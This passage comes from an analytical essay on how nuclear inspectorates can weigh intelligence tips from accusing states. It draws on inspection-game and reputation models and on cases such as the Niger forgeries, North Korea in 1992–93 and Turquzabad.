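The second finding is harder to interpret because fewer suspected facilities could mean either that more sharing deterred states from building them or that states hid them better. Iran's case shows that sharing may achieve little on its own. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, several member states had briefed the IAEA on possible undeclared Iranian activities since the early 1990s, but inspectors still needed Iran's permission to visit the suspected sites. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group exposed secret facilities at a press conference.

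Even with secure storage, the accuser still chooses which evidence to share. Carnegie and Carson expect states to share intelligence that incriminates rivals and withhold intelligence that incriminates them or their friends. An inspectorate that depends on a few governments for its leads may therefore investigate their adversaries more thoroughly than their allies, even if every document it receives is authentic.

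### Why a state may hide a rival's violation

A state may also stay silent to protect the agreement itself. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), model an enforcer that detects a violation which a third state can't see. The game runs as follows:

1. A potential violator decides whether to break the rules.
2. If it does, the enforcer sees this and either publicises the violation or hides it at a small cost.
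3. If the enforcer publicises it, the violator either returns to compliance or continues and accepts punishment.
4. The third state decides whether to break the rules too.

News of a violation can lead the third state to break the rules too, either because it feels threatened or because it concludes that other states take the rules less seriously than it had thought. The enforcer therefore hides a violation if publicity wouldn't reverse it and the third state would comply only if left in doubt. Otherwise the enforcer publicises it. Hiding a violation works only if the third state is unsure of the violator's aims, because a third state that knew them could work out what the violator had done.

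The paper tests this on American policy towards nuclear programmes, using declassified documents. It finds that the United States hid what it knew about Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. In each case officials doubted that they could stop the programme and feared that others would follow. On Israel, Henry Kissinger wrote in 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." Washington also doubted that it could stop Brazil's programme, but publicised it because it saw little risk of imitation. It publicised South Korea's because it expected pressure to work, and the pressure did work.

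The documents on Israel are strong evidence that officials sometimes reasoned this way. The evidence for a wider pattern is weaker, because it rests on a few cases and on the authors' reading of what officials believed. US law also required sanctions on proliferators, which gave Washington a separate reason not to expose its friends. The authors reply that Iraq and India were not allies, but during the 1980s the United States was helping Iraq in its war with Iran. They accept that the sanctions explanation has some force for Pakistan. Their later book also uses Pakistan as an example of staying silent to protect intelligence sources and methods, so the same silence can support either theory.

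For other governments, this means that an accuser's silence is weaker evidence of compliance than it first appears. If the faithful accuser of the running example hid half of its alarms (again an illustrative figure), its silence would lower the probability of a violation only to about 6%, not 2%. The charges it did make would be as informative as before, provided it hid true and false alarms at the same rate. The model can't help governments judge whether a charge is false, because it assumes that the enforcer can't publicise a violation that never happened.

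### Forged and disputed documents

In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA copies of letters that appeared to record Niger selling uranium to Iraq. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, IAEA director general Mohamed ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that the letters were not authentic. His staff had compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. One letter, dated 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989.

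The possibility of forgery limits how much any document can prove. Suppose a violation has a 20% chance of producing a genuine incriminating document that reaches the accuser, and a forged one turns up in 2% of cases whether or not there is a violation. An unchecked document is then about 11 times as likely to appear if there was a violation (22% against 2%), which raises a 10% prior probability of violation to 55%. If experts catch nine in ten forgeries and never reject a genuine document, one that passes is about 101 times as likely to appear if there was a violation, which raises the same prior to 92%.

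If a document fails the check, the probability that the accused state cheated should usually return to what it was before the document appeared, not fall below it, because someone might forge evidence against a guilty state as readily as against an innocent one. The British government maintained that it had other intelligence that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The US-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. That finding was much stronger evidence against the charge than the forgery was.

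Most disputed files are harder to judge than the Niger letters. For example, the United States obtained the "alleged studies" documents, many of them electronic, in 2004, and member states passed them to the IAEA. They described Iranian work on a uranium compound called green salt, on high explosives and on fitting a new payload to a missile. Iran called the documents fabrications but accepted that some of the details were accurate, and said those details concerned civilian or conventional military work.

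In May 2008 the IAEA reported that the material seemed to come from several sources at different times and was detailed and generally consistent. These are useful signs, but a competent forger would also include real names and avoid contradictions. Details that a forger couldn't have known and inspectors can confirm elsewhere are much better evidence. By 2011 the agency had information from more than ten states and from its own enquiries, and judged the material as a whole credible.

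The IAEA's final assessment in 2015 concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003 and had continued some activities afterwards, but that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies. The assessment also found the green salt design technically flawed and inferior to what Iran already had in its declared programme. The flaws show why an inspectorate should judge each item separately even when it accepts the overall charge, though they don't prove that anyone forged that part of the file.

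In January 2018, Israel removed half a ton of files from Iran's nuclear archive. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2019), a Washington think tank that opposed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the archive shows that weapons work continued on a smaller scale after 2003 and identifies sites the IAEA had not known about. Half a ton of files is far harder to forge than a few letters and contains many more details to check. The evidence is still selective, because Israel took only part of the archive and then decided what to share.

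### What an inspectorate can demand

An inspectorate can't force a state to hand over intelligence, but it can set conditions for relying on it, such as asking for the raw data. For a satellite image, this would mean the original file with the time, position and sensor settings, not a cropped and labelled picture. The inspectorate's analysts could then look for signs of alteration and test other interpretations. Carnegie and Carson note that the IAEA has hired experts in satellite imagery, who can also compare a state's images with commercial ones.

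The inspectorate can also ask for all the images the accuser chose from, or at least a list of every image taken of the site over an agreed period. If the accuser won't release all ten images, the inspectorate could pick two at random. Two suspicious images chosen this way would have a likelihood ratio of 25, however many the accuser had taken. The weakness is that only the accuser knows whether the list is complete, although commercial operators' catalogues are easier to check than those of spy agencies.

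Provenance is the record of who produced an item, how the accuser obtained it and who has handled it since. It is often the most sensitive thing to request, because the answer may identify an intelligence agent. An inspectorate could have a few of its staff read the record without keeping a copy. Even a partial answer would help the inspectorate tell whether two reports that seem to confirm each other came from the same person.

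If the accuser refuses, the inspectorate can assume heavy selection and use a lower row of the table. This assumption would sometimes be unfair to a faithful accuser with a secret to protect. It becomes fairer as the inspectorate gets better at keeping secrets, because a state that could safely show its evidence in private has less excuse for withholding it. A reliable confidentiality system restores some of the pressure to disclose found in Milgrom's model, although an accuser can still claim to have no more evidence.

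Leaks weaken that pressure. In 2012 someone gave the Associated Press a graph said to show Iranian calculations of a nuclear explosion, and physicists soon pointed out a serious numerical error in it. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2012) warned that the IAEA would badly damage its technical and political credibility if it didn't vet such material rigorously and handle it carefully.

Secrecy also makes it harder for the accused to defend itself. Those who supplied the alleged studies material to the IAEA didn't allow it to give Iran copies of much of it, so Iran had to answer documents that it couldn't examine properly. An accused state may be the only one able to show that a letterhead is wrong or that an official was abroad on the date of a meeting. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* reports a proposal for the IAEA's board to adopt a formal procedure for using intelligence,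 modelled on those of the organisations that monitor the chemical weapons and nuclear test bans. It also warns the IAEA against giving intelligence agencies feedback on whether their information is accurate. Such feedback could help an agency drop a bad source, but a dishonest agency could also use it to make its next forgery more convincing.

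## How can a tip be useful when nobody trusts its source?

An inspectorate that can't tell whether an accuser's evidence is genuine can still send inspectors to check. Inspectors can visit far fewer sites than a state could use for cheating, so even a doubtful lead may be much better than none. How much better depends on how the inspectorate would otherwise choose which sites to visit. Game theorists have studied that choice since the 1960s, originally for arms control.

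### The inspection game

In the simplest inspection game, a state decides whether to violate an agreement and an inspectorate decides whether to inspect. Neither sees the other's decision first. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, give these payoffs, with the state's first in each cell:

| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Comply | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

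The game has no pure-strategy equilibrium, in which each side makes a definite choice, for the same reason as in Weissenberger's model. A state that is sure to be inspected complies, so inspecting it isn't worthwhile, but a state that expects no inspection violates the agreement.

The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning each side acts at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. If the inspectorate inspects with probability 2/3, the state gets 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0 on average from violating, the same as from complying. If the state violates with probability 1/4, the inspectorate gets −1/2 on average whether it inspects or not.

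Real inspectors sometimes miss violations. Let *d* be the probability that an inspection detects a violation, *g* the state's gain from an undetected violation, *f* its penalty if caught, and *c* the cost of an inspection. Kolokoltsov and colleagues give the equilibrium as

- probability of an inspection = *g* / (*d* × (*g* + *f*));
- probability of a violation = *c* / (*d* × (*g* + *f*)).

This holds only if a state that expects an inspection would rather comply than violate, which requires *d* × *f* to be greater than (1 − *d*) × *g*. If *d* is too low, the state will violate even when it knows inspectors are coming.

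The second formula assumes that the inspectorate collects the penalty *f*, as a tax office does, but an arms control inspectorate collects no fines. Kolokoltsov and colleagues cite work by George Tsebelis in which a heavier penalty changes how often the authorities inspect but does not change how often people offend. This is because the offence rate has to keep the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, so it depends only on the inspector's payoffs.

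Melvin Dresher extended the game to multiple periods. The inspectorate has a fixed number of visits, fewer than the number of periods, and the state, which can count the visits, violates at most once. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2016) gives a general solution. Suppose the inspectorate has one visit to use in twelve months, and the penalty for a detected violation equals the gain from an undetected one. The inspectorate should visit in each of the first eleven months with probability 1/13 and in the last month with probability 2/13. The last month has a higher probability because a state that has seen the visit can cheat safely for the rest of the year.

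Von Stengel also allows several violations that differ in value, such as repeated thefts of nuclear material in which the last theft completes a bomb. The inspectorate's best schedule is random and does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded, so the inspectorate can follow it without knowing that number. If it can commit to this schedule in advance, the state complies as long as any visits remain.

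### One site in fifty

Suppose the state in the running example has 50 sites where it could hide a violation, such as workshops, tunnels or data centres, and the inspectorate can visit only one. Inspectors at the right site detect the violation 70% of the time. These numbers, like the others in the example, are illustrative.

A visit to a randomly chosen site has a 10% × 1/50 × 70% = 0.14% chance of finding a violation, or about one in 700.

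Now suppose that an accuser of unknown type names a site, and the accusation raises the probability of a violation from 10% to 16%. If any violation is at the named site, a visit there succeeds with probability 16% × 70% = 11.2%, which is 80 times the chance without the tip. The higher probability of a violation accounts for only a factor of 1.6, and knowing where to look accounts for the remaining factor of 50.

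A tip can therefore be useful even from a known opportunist. Its charge carries no information, but it has a good reason to name the most suspicious site it knows of, since a find would vindicate it. If it names the site its intelligence points to, and guesses when its intelligence has found nothing, a visit succeeds with probability 5.6%. That is still 40 times better than a random visit. (Allowing for such guesses also lowers the 11.2% for an accuser of unknown type to about 10%.)

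Tips also help deter violations. With one random visit, *d* is 70% / 50 = 1.4%, so the condition above requires a penalty about 70 times the gain from cheating. If the accuser's intelligence locates 80% of violations and inspectors follow every tip, *d* is at least 56%, and a penalty somewhat smaller than the gain is enough.

What the inspectors find changes the probability of a violation again. If they find nothing, it falls from 16% to about 5%. If they report a violation, and would do so by mistake at 1% of innocent sites, it rises to

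(0.16 × 0.70) / (0.16 × 0.70 + 0.84 × 0.01) = 93%

The next table gives the same calculation for other accusers, again assuming that any violation is at the named site.

| Accuser | Probability of a violation before the visit | After a clean visit | After a find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 64% | 35% | 99% |
| Unknown type | 16% | 5% | 93% |
| Known opportunist | 10% | 3% | 89% |

Once inspectors find evidence, it hardly matters who gave the tip, because the proof is what they saw and measured. Even a known opportunist's tip can lead to a find that raises the probability of cheating above 80%, the threshold for leaving the agreement in the running example.

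Trust matters more in the other columns. A known opportunist's charge leaves the probability of cheating at 10%, below the 12.5% needed to justify an inspection, so the inspectorate might not inspect. A clean inspection leaves little chance that an opportunist's charge was right, but a one-in-three chance that a faithful accuser's was.

Trust also matters if the accuser could have planted the evidence. If there were a 5% chance of planted evidence at an innocent site, a find would raise the probability of cheating to only 69% for an accuser of unknown type. Inspectors therefore need to check who had access to the site before them, as well as whether their instruments work.

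### Choosing which claims to check

An inspectorate may receive more leads than it can follow. Several governments may each want a full investigation of their own rival, and each knows better than the inspectorate how strong its lead is. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, study this problem in a general form. Someone has a single prize to give to one of several claimants, such as a dean with one job to give to a department. The claimants can't bid money for it, but the dean can check any claim at a cost. The best method works as follows:

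1. The dean chooses a favoured claimant and a threshold in advance.
2. Each claimant reports how valuable it would be to give it the prize, and the dean subtracts the cost of checking that report.
3. If every result except the favoured claimant's is below the threshold, the favoured claimant gets the prize without a check.
4. Otherwise the dean checks the claim with the highest result and awards the prize only if the claim is true.

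Exaggerating never helps a claimant, because an inflated claim can win only if it passes a check. The dean also saves money by checking at most one claim, and none when little is at stake. The favoured claimant is more likely to be one whose claims are expensive to check, or whose value is predictably high.

For an inspectorate, the prize would be a full investigation, and the check might be a study of satellite images or a short visit. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that their results extend to someone who sometimes prefers to keep the prize. An inspectorate would do this by keeping its team on the routine programme unless a lead looked strong enough to be worth checking. The model assumes that claimants know the truth and that checks always reveal it. The inspectors in the running example make mistakes, so they would pass only 1% of false claims but wrongly reject 30% of true ones.

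Accusers may also respond to inspections by disclosing less. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) models a sender (here, the accuser) that wants its audience (here, other governments) to act. The sender can spend resources to produce public evidence, and each member of the audience then decides whether to spend resources to learn the truth.

In the simplest version, governments act if they think a violation is at least 50% likely. Suppose their costs of checking are spread evenly between zero and the full cost of a wrong decision. If public evidence puts the probability at 30%, no government acts without checking. 30% of governments check, and 30% of those checks confirm the charge, so on average 9% of governments act. Halving the cost of checking doubles this to 18%. But if the evidence puts the probability at 50%, halving the cost reduces the share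 that acts from 75% to 50%, because more governments check and discover that the accused is innocent.

Cheaper checks thus make weak public evidence more useful to the accuser and strong evidence less useful. Lukyanov and Safaryan show that, for some checking costs, making checks cheaper leads the accuser to stop providing public evidence. More governments then check, but every type is less well informed on average, and the accuser is worse off too. An inspectorate that welcomes tips should therefore still press the accuser for its evidence. Reporting findings to all the parties may help, because wider sharing of results increases disclosure in part of the range where cheaper checks reduce it.

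### Why an inspectorate shouldn't follow every tip

Acting on every tip can also endanger informants. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models an authority that relies on an informant to report an offender. The informant can't prove anything. The offender can punish the informant but sees only whether the authority intervenes.

If the authority inspects after every report and never without one, an inspection proves that the informant talked. The offender threatens severe retaliation if inspectors ever come. The informant therefore stays silent, so inspectors never come and the offender never has to carry out the threat.

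The authority can prevent this by sometimes inspecting without a report, so that the informant can plausibly deny having talked. The threat also becomes more of a burden for the offender, which would have to punish even a silent informant whenever inspectors came.

It may also be best to ignore some reports. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's numerical example, the offence is worth 5 to the offender and an inspection lowers the offender's payoff by 10, so inspecting after half of all reports is just enough to deter the offence. With the other payoffs in the example, the informant will speak only if inspections are at most about 9.7 times as likely after a report as without one, so the authority must also inspect in about 5% of cases where it has received no report. If it followed every report, it would have to inspect in about 10% of those cases to give the informant the same protection, which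 would double the number of needless inspections.

This cover also protects malicious informants, who can make false reports more safely. A lack of reports doesn't show that there are no offences, because threats may be keeping informants silent. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest first providing enough cover for informants to speak, then increasing both inspection rates in the same proportion. This leaves informants' cover unchanged, so a change in their reports shows that offenders have changed their behaviour. The published version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), keeps the central result that an authority that responds too strongly to reports will stop receiving them.

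The accused can intimidate some sources, though not satellites. It can arrest an agent or cut off trade with a small neighbour. Routine visits give the agent and the neighbour some cover. If inspectors visit ten of the 50 sites at random each year, any given site has a 20% chance of a visit without a tip. A tip that made the visit certain would raise that chance only fivefold. The accused would be suspicious when inspectors arrived at the one site where it was cheating, but it couldn't be sure that anyone had talked.

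### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA entered into force on 10 April 1992. In May the country declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples, and by July the results conflicted with the declaration. In a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, then its director general, compared the plutonium and the nuclear waste to two gloves that don't match, meaning that there had to be more of both somewhere.

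Blix said these findings made the agency very interested in information from "a third party" about possible waste sites at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre. Waste was a good thing to look for because separating each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of it, while a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist.

North Korea allowed brief visits to two sites on 11 and 14 September. One turned out not to be nuclear, and the agency dropped it. At the other, officials saw what looked like a one-storey building containing some military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed a lower storey, since hidden by landscaping, that looked designed for nuclear waste. Pictures from that autumn also showed another apparent waste site covered with earth, with its road gone and new trees in place.

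North Korea objected to further visits, partly because the agency was using a third party's information. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency replied that its own samples had cast doubt on the declaration, so it couldn't ignore information about where the missing waste might be. Acton notes that arms control agreements generally permit states to share intelligence with inspectorates, but that the practice is controversial.

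On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of the building and the covered site. The agency had never used this power to demand access to an undeclared site. Its board saw the satellite pictures in a closed session and endorsed the request on 25 February. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement.

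That finding was based on North Korea's refusal of access, and the case for demanding access rested largely on the agency's own samples, so distrust of the third party was not a good reason to reject the finding. But the tip itself remained unconfirmed. In January 1994, a British minister told Parliament that North Korea was still refusing inspection of the two sites (Hansard, 1994).

### Turquzabad, 2018–19

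In September 2018 Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, publicly called a site in the Turquzabad district of Tehran a "secret atomic warehouse". He alleged that it had held 15 kg of radioactive material, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). Israel was Iran's open enemy and wanted other governments to take a harder line against Iran, so they had good reason to discount the charge.

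According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency couldn't confirm the claim at first, so it began to watch the site in commercial satellite images instead of confronting Iran. From early November it saw people scraping and landscaping the ground. In January 2019 it asked Iran about the site, and Iran denied that there had been any undeclared material or activities there. Inspectors took samples at the site on 22 February.

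They found man-made particles of natural uranium. The IAEA (2021) reported that the particles' composition indicated they might come from uranium conversion, the chemical processing that precedes enrichment. Later analysis also found particles of low-enriched uranium. This laboratory method can detect less than a millionth of a gram, but FDD (2019) notes that each sample describes only the exact spot it came from.

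Iran first said that the site was a scrapyard and might have received old equipment from a declared nuclear facility. The agency checked this and found that the particles lacked impurities common at the plant Iran had named. Iran later blamed sabotage. It replied to the 2025 report in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which the agency circulated. The reply rejected evidence supplied by a "staunch enemy" and said that the landscaping was minor work that a tenant had done before handing back the property.

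Netanyahu had named the site in a speech, so the possibility of planted evidence deserved serious attention. The agency asked Iran whether security cameras there had recorded any sabotage. Iran answered that it had installed the cameras only after the speech, but the agency found earlier photographs of them, some from Iranian media. Iran denies that such photographs exist.

The uranium is stronger evidence against planting. Some particles had the same unusual isotopic signature as uranium that Iran used in metal-making experiments at a Tehran laboratory between 1995 and 2000. Almost all of that uranium came from one foreign supplier, and the material left from the experiments had been under IAEA seal since 2003. A saboteur would have needed uranium of the same origin. Iran says the agency never told it about the match.

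By 2025 the agency had concluded that Turquzabad had stored undeclared nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, note that the agency had also linked the site to three others in an undeclared nuclear programme. A distrusted accuser had sent inspectors to the right place, where they found evidence that didn't depend on its word. Inspectors could not confirm Netanyahu's figure of 15 kg from the particles, because traces show what kind of material was present but not how much.

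### Delays, decoys and diversions

Inspectors reached Turquzabad nearly five months after the speech. According to the agency's report, the clean-up began in July 2018, before the speech, and continued long after it. Inspectors found traces, but the agency thinks some of the containers may have been removed intact in 2018 and taken to an unknown destination. It still doesn't know what became of their contents.

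A delay gives the accused time to remove evidence, so a visit that finds no violation is much less reassuring. Suppose that removing evidence reduces the inspectors' chance of detecting a violation from 70% to 20%. A visit that finds no violation then lowers the probability of one only from 16% to 13%. A public tip invites the accused to remove evidence because they hear it as soon as the inspectorate does. A private tip may leak. For example, the IAEA has conclusive evidence that Iran collected and analysed the agency's highly confidential documents.

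Following up on one tip can also warn the accused about other sites. Demolition began at Marivan, another site under investigation, immediately after the agency told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad. Satellite images taken from the moment a tip arrives can partly make up for slow access, because they may show the clean-up. But a clean-up is weaker evidence than the material would have been, since buildings are also demolished for ordinary reasons.

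A tip is of little use if inspectors can't visit at all. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (November 2026) reported that Iran had not yet let the IAEA inspect an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the year before. The IAEA didn't know the plant's exact location, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*.

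Some tips are decoys, because an opportunist may name a site at random if it wants only the publicity, or name a site it wants to spy on. If every opportunist in the running example named sites at random, a visit prompted by an accuser of unknown type would succeed about 5% of the time instead of 11%, which is still far more often than a visit without a tip.

The accused can do more harm with a decoy than the accuser can. It could feed a rival's agents false information that leads inspectors to an innocent site, then claim that the search proved its innocence. If inspectors thought that half of all tips about a guilty state named the wrong site, a clean visit should lower their estimate of the probability of a violation only from 16% to 11%. An inspectorate can limit the damage by reporting only that it found nothing at a particular site, rather than that the state is complying. Tips can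 also be wrong by mistake. Most of the tips that UN inspectors followed in Iraq before the 2003 war led to nothing.

An accuser may also send tips, possibly even true ones, to keep inspectors away from its own violations. In the game at the start of this section, a state complies only if it expects an inspection with probability at least 2/3. Suppose the inspectorate normally inspects the accuser with probability 70%, but a stream of tips about its rival ties up inspectors and reduces this to 50%. Violating then brings the accuser an average of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while complying brings it nothing.

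The inspectorate can prevent this by reserving a minimum number of visits for each state and never diverting them to follow up tips about another state. Making these visits at random would also protect informants, because it would be harder to tell which visits followed a tip. But each reserved visit leaves one fewer for sites that someone has named. In the running example, a random visit is only one-eightieth as likely to find a violation as a visit to a named site.

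## Do false alarms cost the accuser enough to keep it honest?

When inspectors follow a tip and find nothing, or a charge turns out years later to be unfounded, others may be less willing to believe the accuser the next time it needs them to. States accuse the same rivals in front of the same audiences for decades, so this loss of credibility could be large enough to keep even a selfish accuser honest.

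Anne Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2002) bases a theory of diplomacy on this idea. In its model, states face a series of disputes and can threaten to fight. A threat carries no penalty in itself, but a state caught bluffing gets a reputation for it, and opponents then give its threats less weight. States often speak honestly so that they can keep winning disputes with believable threats instead of wars. They may even concede an issue they care little about so that others believe them on one they care about more. An accuser reasoning this way would drop a doubtful charge over a minor breach and save its credibility for a serious one. But a false accusation can go undisproved for decades, whereas a bluff is usually exposed quickly if the opponent stands firm.

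Liars also want others to believe them later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. People become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and this credibility can sustain long relationships without binding contracts. In some situations, though, they gain by deceiving those who have come to trust them.

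### How likely exposure has to be

Let *g* be what a false accusation gains the accuser now, and *r* the probability that others find out it was false. Let *v* be the value to the accuser, in each later period, of having others believe it. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the accuser gives to the next period compared with this one. An accuser that loses its credibility for good then loses

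*v* × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = *v* × δ / (1 − δ)

It loses this only if others expose the lie, so honesty pays when

*g* ≤ *r* × *v* × δ / (1 − δ)

Suppose *g* is 5, *v* is 1 and δ is 0.9. The accuser would lose 9 if exposed, so the probability of exposure must be at least 5/9, or 56%, to keep it honest. The next table shows how this minimum changes if distrust is temporary, exposure comes late, or the accuser is less patient.

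| Assumption changed | Loss if exposed | Probability of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 56% |
| Others forgive after ten periods | 5.9 | 85% |
| Others forgive after five periods | 3.7 | Even certainty is too little |
| Exposure comes five periods later | 5.3 | 94% |
| δ is 0.8 | 4.0 | Even certainty is too little |

Other governments have a reason to forgive a false alarm, because ignoring a well-informed accuser hurts them too. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) studies an expert who repeatedly advises the same decision-maker and is its only source of information. The decision-maker could keep the expert honest by threatening to ignore all future advice after one lie. But once the expert had lied, both would be better off starting again, and an expert who expects this has less to fear from lying.

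Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that no arrangement immune to such renegotiation gives the decision-maker anything close to its best outcome. In the efficient arrangements that remain, the expert can be truthful, but the decision-maker has to compromise on how it responds. Governments that depended on one state's satellites might therefore have to answer its true charges somewhat more harshly than they would like. Governments with other sources of information can more credibly threaten to ignore its future accusations.

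The value of credibility, *v*, also depends on whether governments listen to accusations. In the babbling equilibrium, they ignore every accusation, so *v* is zero. An accuser then loses nothing by lying, which gives governments a good reason to keep ignoring it.

### What each outcome reveals about the accuser

In the running example, half of all accusers are faithful and half are opportunists that always accuse. Suppose that an accuser makes a charge and that conclusive evidence later shows the rival was complying. A faithful accuser makes such a mistake in 5% of compliant cases, while an opportunist accuses in all of them. The probability that the accuser is faithful therefore falls from 50% to

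(0.50 × 0.05) / (0.50 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 1) = 4.8%

Its next charge would raise the probability of a violation only from 10% to 10.3%.

If the evidence instead confirms the charge, the accuser still loses a little trust, because a faithful accuser detects only 80% of violations, while an opportunist always accuses and so never misses one. The probability that the accuser is faithful falls to 0.40 / 0.90 = 44%.

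Most of the damage to an accuser's reputation happens before anyone knows whether the charge is true. Faithful accusers make a charge in only 12.5% of all cases, so making one lowers the probability that the accuser is faithful from 50% to 11%. If the charge is then confirmed, most of that drop is reversed.

An accuser builds trust by staying silent when its rival complies. A faithful accuser is right in 64% of its charges and an opportunist in 10%, almost entirely because the faithful accuser charges innocent states less often. If opportunists always accuse, a single silence proves that an accuser is faithful.

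Real opportunists would sometimes stay silent. The next table gives the probability that an accuser is faithful, starting from a prior of 50%, for three kinds of opportunist. The opportunist in the middle column ignores its intelligence and accuses at random half of the time. The one in the last column accuses after every alarm, and half of the time when there is no alarm.

| What happened | Always accuses | Accuses at random | Accuses after alarms and half the time otherwise |
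|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, shown to be false | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| Charge, confirmed | 44% | 62% | 47% |
| Silence, rival was complying | 100% | 66% | 67% |
| Silence, rival was cheating | 100% | 29% | 67% |

A confirmed charge builds trust only in the middle column, where the opportunist rather foolishly stays silent after half of its alarms, even though a charge is most likely to prove true after an alarm. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, proves a general version of this point for an adviser who may be biased towards one decision and whose information is sometimes wrong. If the adviser's words carry any information, recommending that decision always lowers the adviser's reputation, even when the advice turns out to be right, and recommending the opposite always raises it.

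Silence about a violation is harder to interpret than the last row suggests, because the accuser may have known and kept quiet. In the model of Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), a known adversary with a secret source withholds its information for a while to appear ignorant, so that its target will act more openly.

In the last column, each period in which the accuser stays silent about a compliant rival doubles the odds that the accuser is faithful. If a false alarm had cut the probability that it is faithful to 9%, four such periods would bring it back to 60%. The accuser loses only 3.1 by going without *v* for four periods, less than the 5 it gains from the false accusation. Governments that update their beliefs correctly may thus forgive too quickly to deter lying.

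### Why an opportunist tells the truth for a while

During the Second World War, Germany gained control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept it transmitting to Moscow. At least at first, some of the messages were accurate and important. The Germans presumably wanted Moscow to trust the network so they could use it to deceive Moscow at a decisive moment.

An opportunist accuser can do the same by accusing only after an alarm until an occasion when a false charge would be worth far more than usual. Until then its record looks the same as a faithful accuser's, so the probability that it is faithful stays at 50%. If every opportunist did this, all early charges would follow an alarm, and governments could treat them as 64% likely to be true, but a charge on the high-value occasion as only 16% likely.

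If the big occasion isn't much more valuable than the others, opportunists can't all wait for it in equilibrium, because some would do better to lie early, when governments would believe them. Instead, some lie early and others wait, in proportions that leave neither group with anything to gain by switching. Bils and colleagues summarize the usual pattern in such models as a period of building trust followed by exploitation, which destroys the trust.

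Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, tested this with pairs of participants who played twenty rounds. In each round, the sender knew whether the right answer was 0 or 1 and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver made an estimate, then learned the truth. Human senders earned more the further the receiver's estimate was from the right answer, but between 10% and 20% of the senders were computers that always told the truth. The fifth round counted five or ten times as much as the others.

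About a quarter of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. The equilibrium prediction was 8% to 18%, depending on the variant. This tactic earned more than the other strategies the experimenters observed, because most receivers who hadn't yet caught a lie were not cautious in the fifth round.

Ettinger and Jehiel can explain the results by assuming that three-quarters of participants reason coarsely. A coarse receiver knows that human senders lie half the time overall, and assumes that they do so in every round. Four true messages then raise the receiver's estimate of the probability that the sender is a computer from 20% to 80%, just before a clever human sender would lie. Governments have more time and expertise than participants in an experiment, but they could make the same mistake if they judged an accuser by its record on minor charges and ignored how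 much more it stood to gain from the current one.

Trust can also increase the temptation to lie. The more governments believe an accuser, the more they will do in response to its accusations, and the larger *g* becomes. Grant (2021), in *Trusting a Double Agent*, finds a similar effect in a game between two rival intelligence organisations and an agent who deals with both. Greater trust from one organisation makes the agent more inclined to work against it, because she can gain the advantage she seeks only at the expense of someone who trusts her.

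### Mistakes and lies

An honest mistake is a false charge that the accuser's intelligence supported at the time. A lie is a charge that the accuser doesn't believe or has no intelligence to support. Outsiders may be unable to tell the two apart. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to people whose private information is sometimes wrong, such as financial gurus. Because such people can make honest mistakes, opportunists among them can manipulate prices repeatedly without anyone ever being certain that they lied.

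An opportunist is hardest to tell from a faithful accuser when it seldom lies. Suppose it accuses after every alarm and in only 5% of cases without one. It would accuse a compliant rival 9.75% of the time, compared with 5% for a faithful accuser. If an accusation were then exposed as false, the probability that the accuser is faithful would fall only from 50% to 34%.

Governments could respond by punishing every false charge equally, whatever its cause. This would deter opportunists, but it would also silence careful accusers. Take an accuser that shares other governments' aims and has a warning that is true with probability *q*. With the running example's harms of 7 for a missed inspection and 1 for a needless one, the warning is worth giving if *q* is above 12.5%. Now suppose that a false warning also brings the accuser an expected loss of credibility of 5, just enough to deter the opportunist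 above. The accuser will give the warning only if

7 × *q* ≥ (1 − *q*) × (1 + 5), which means *q* ≥ 46%

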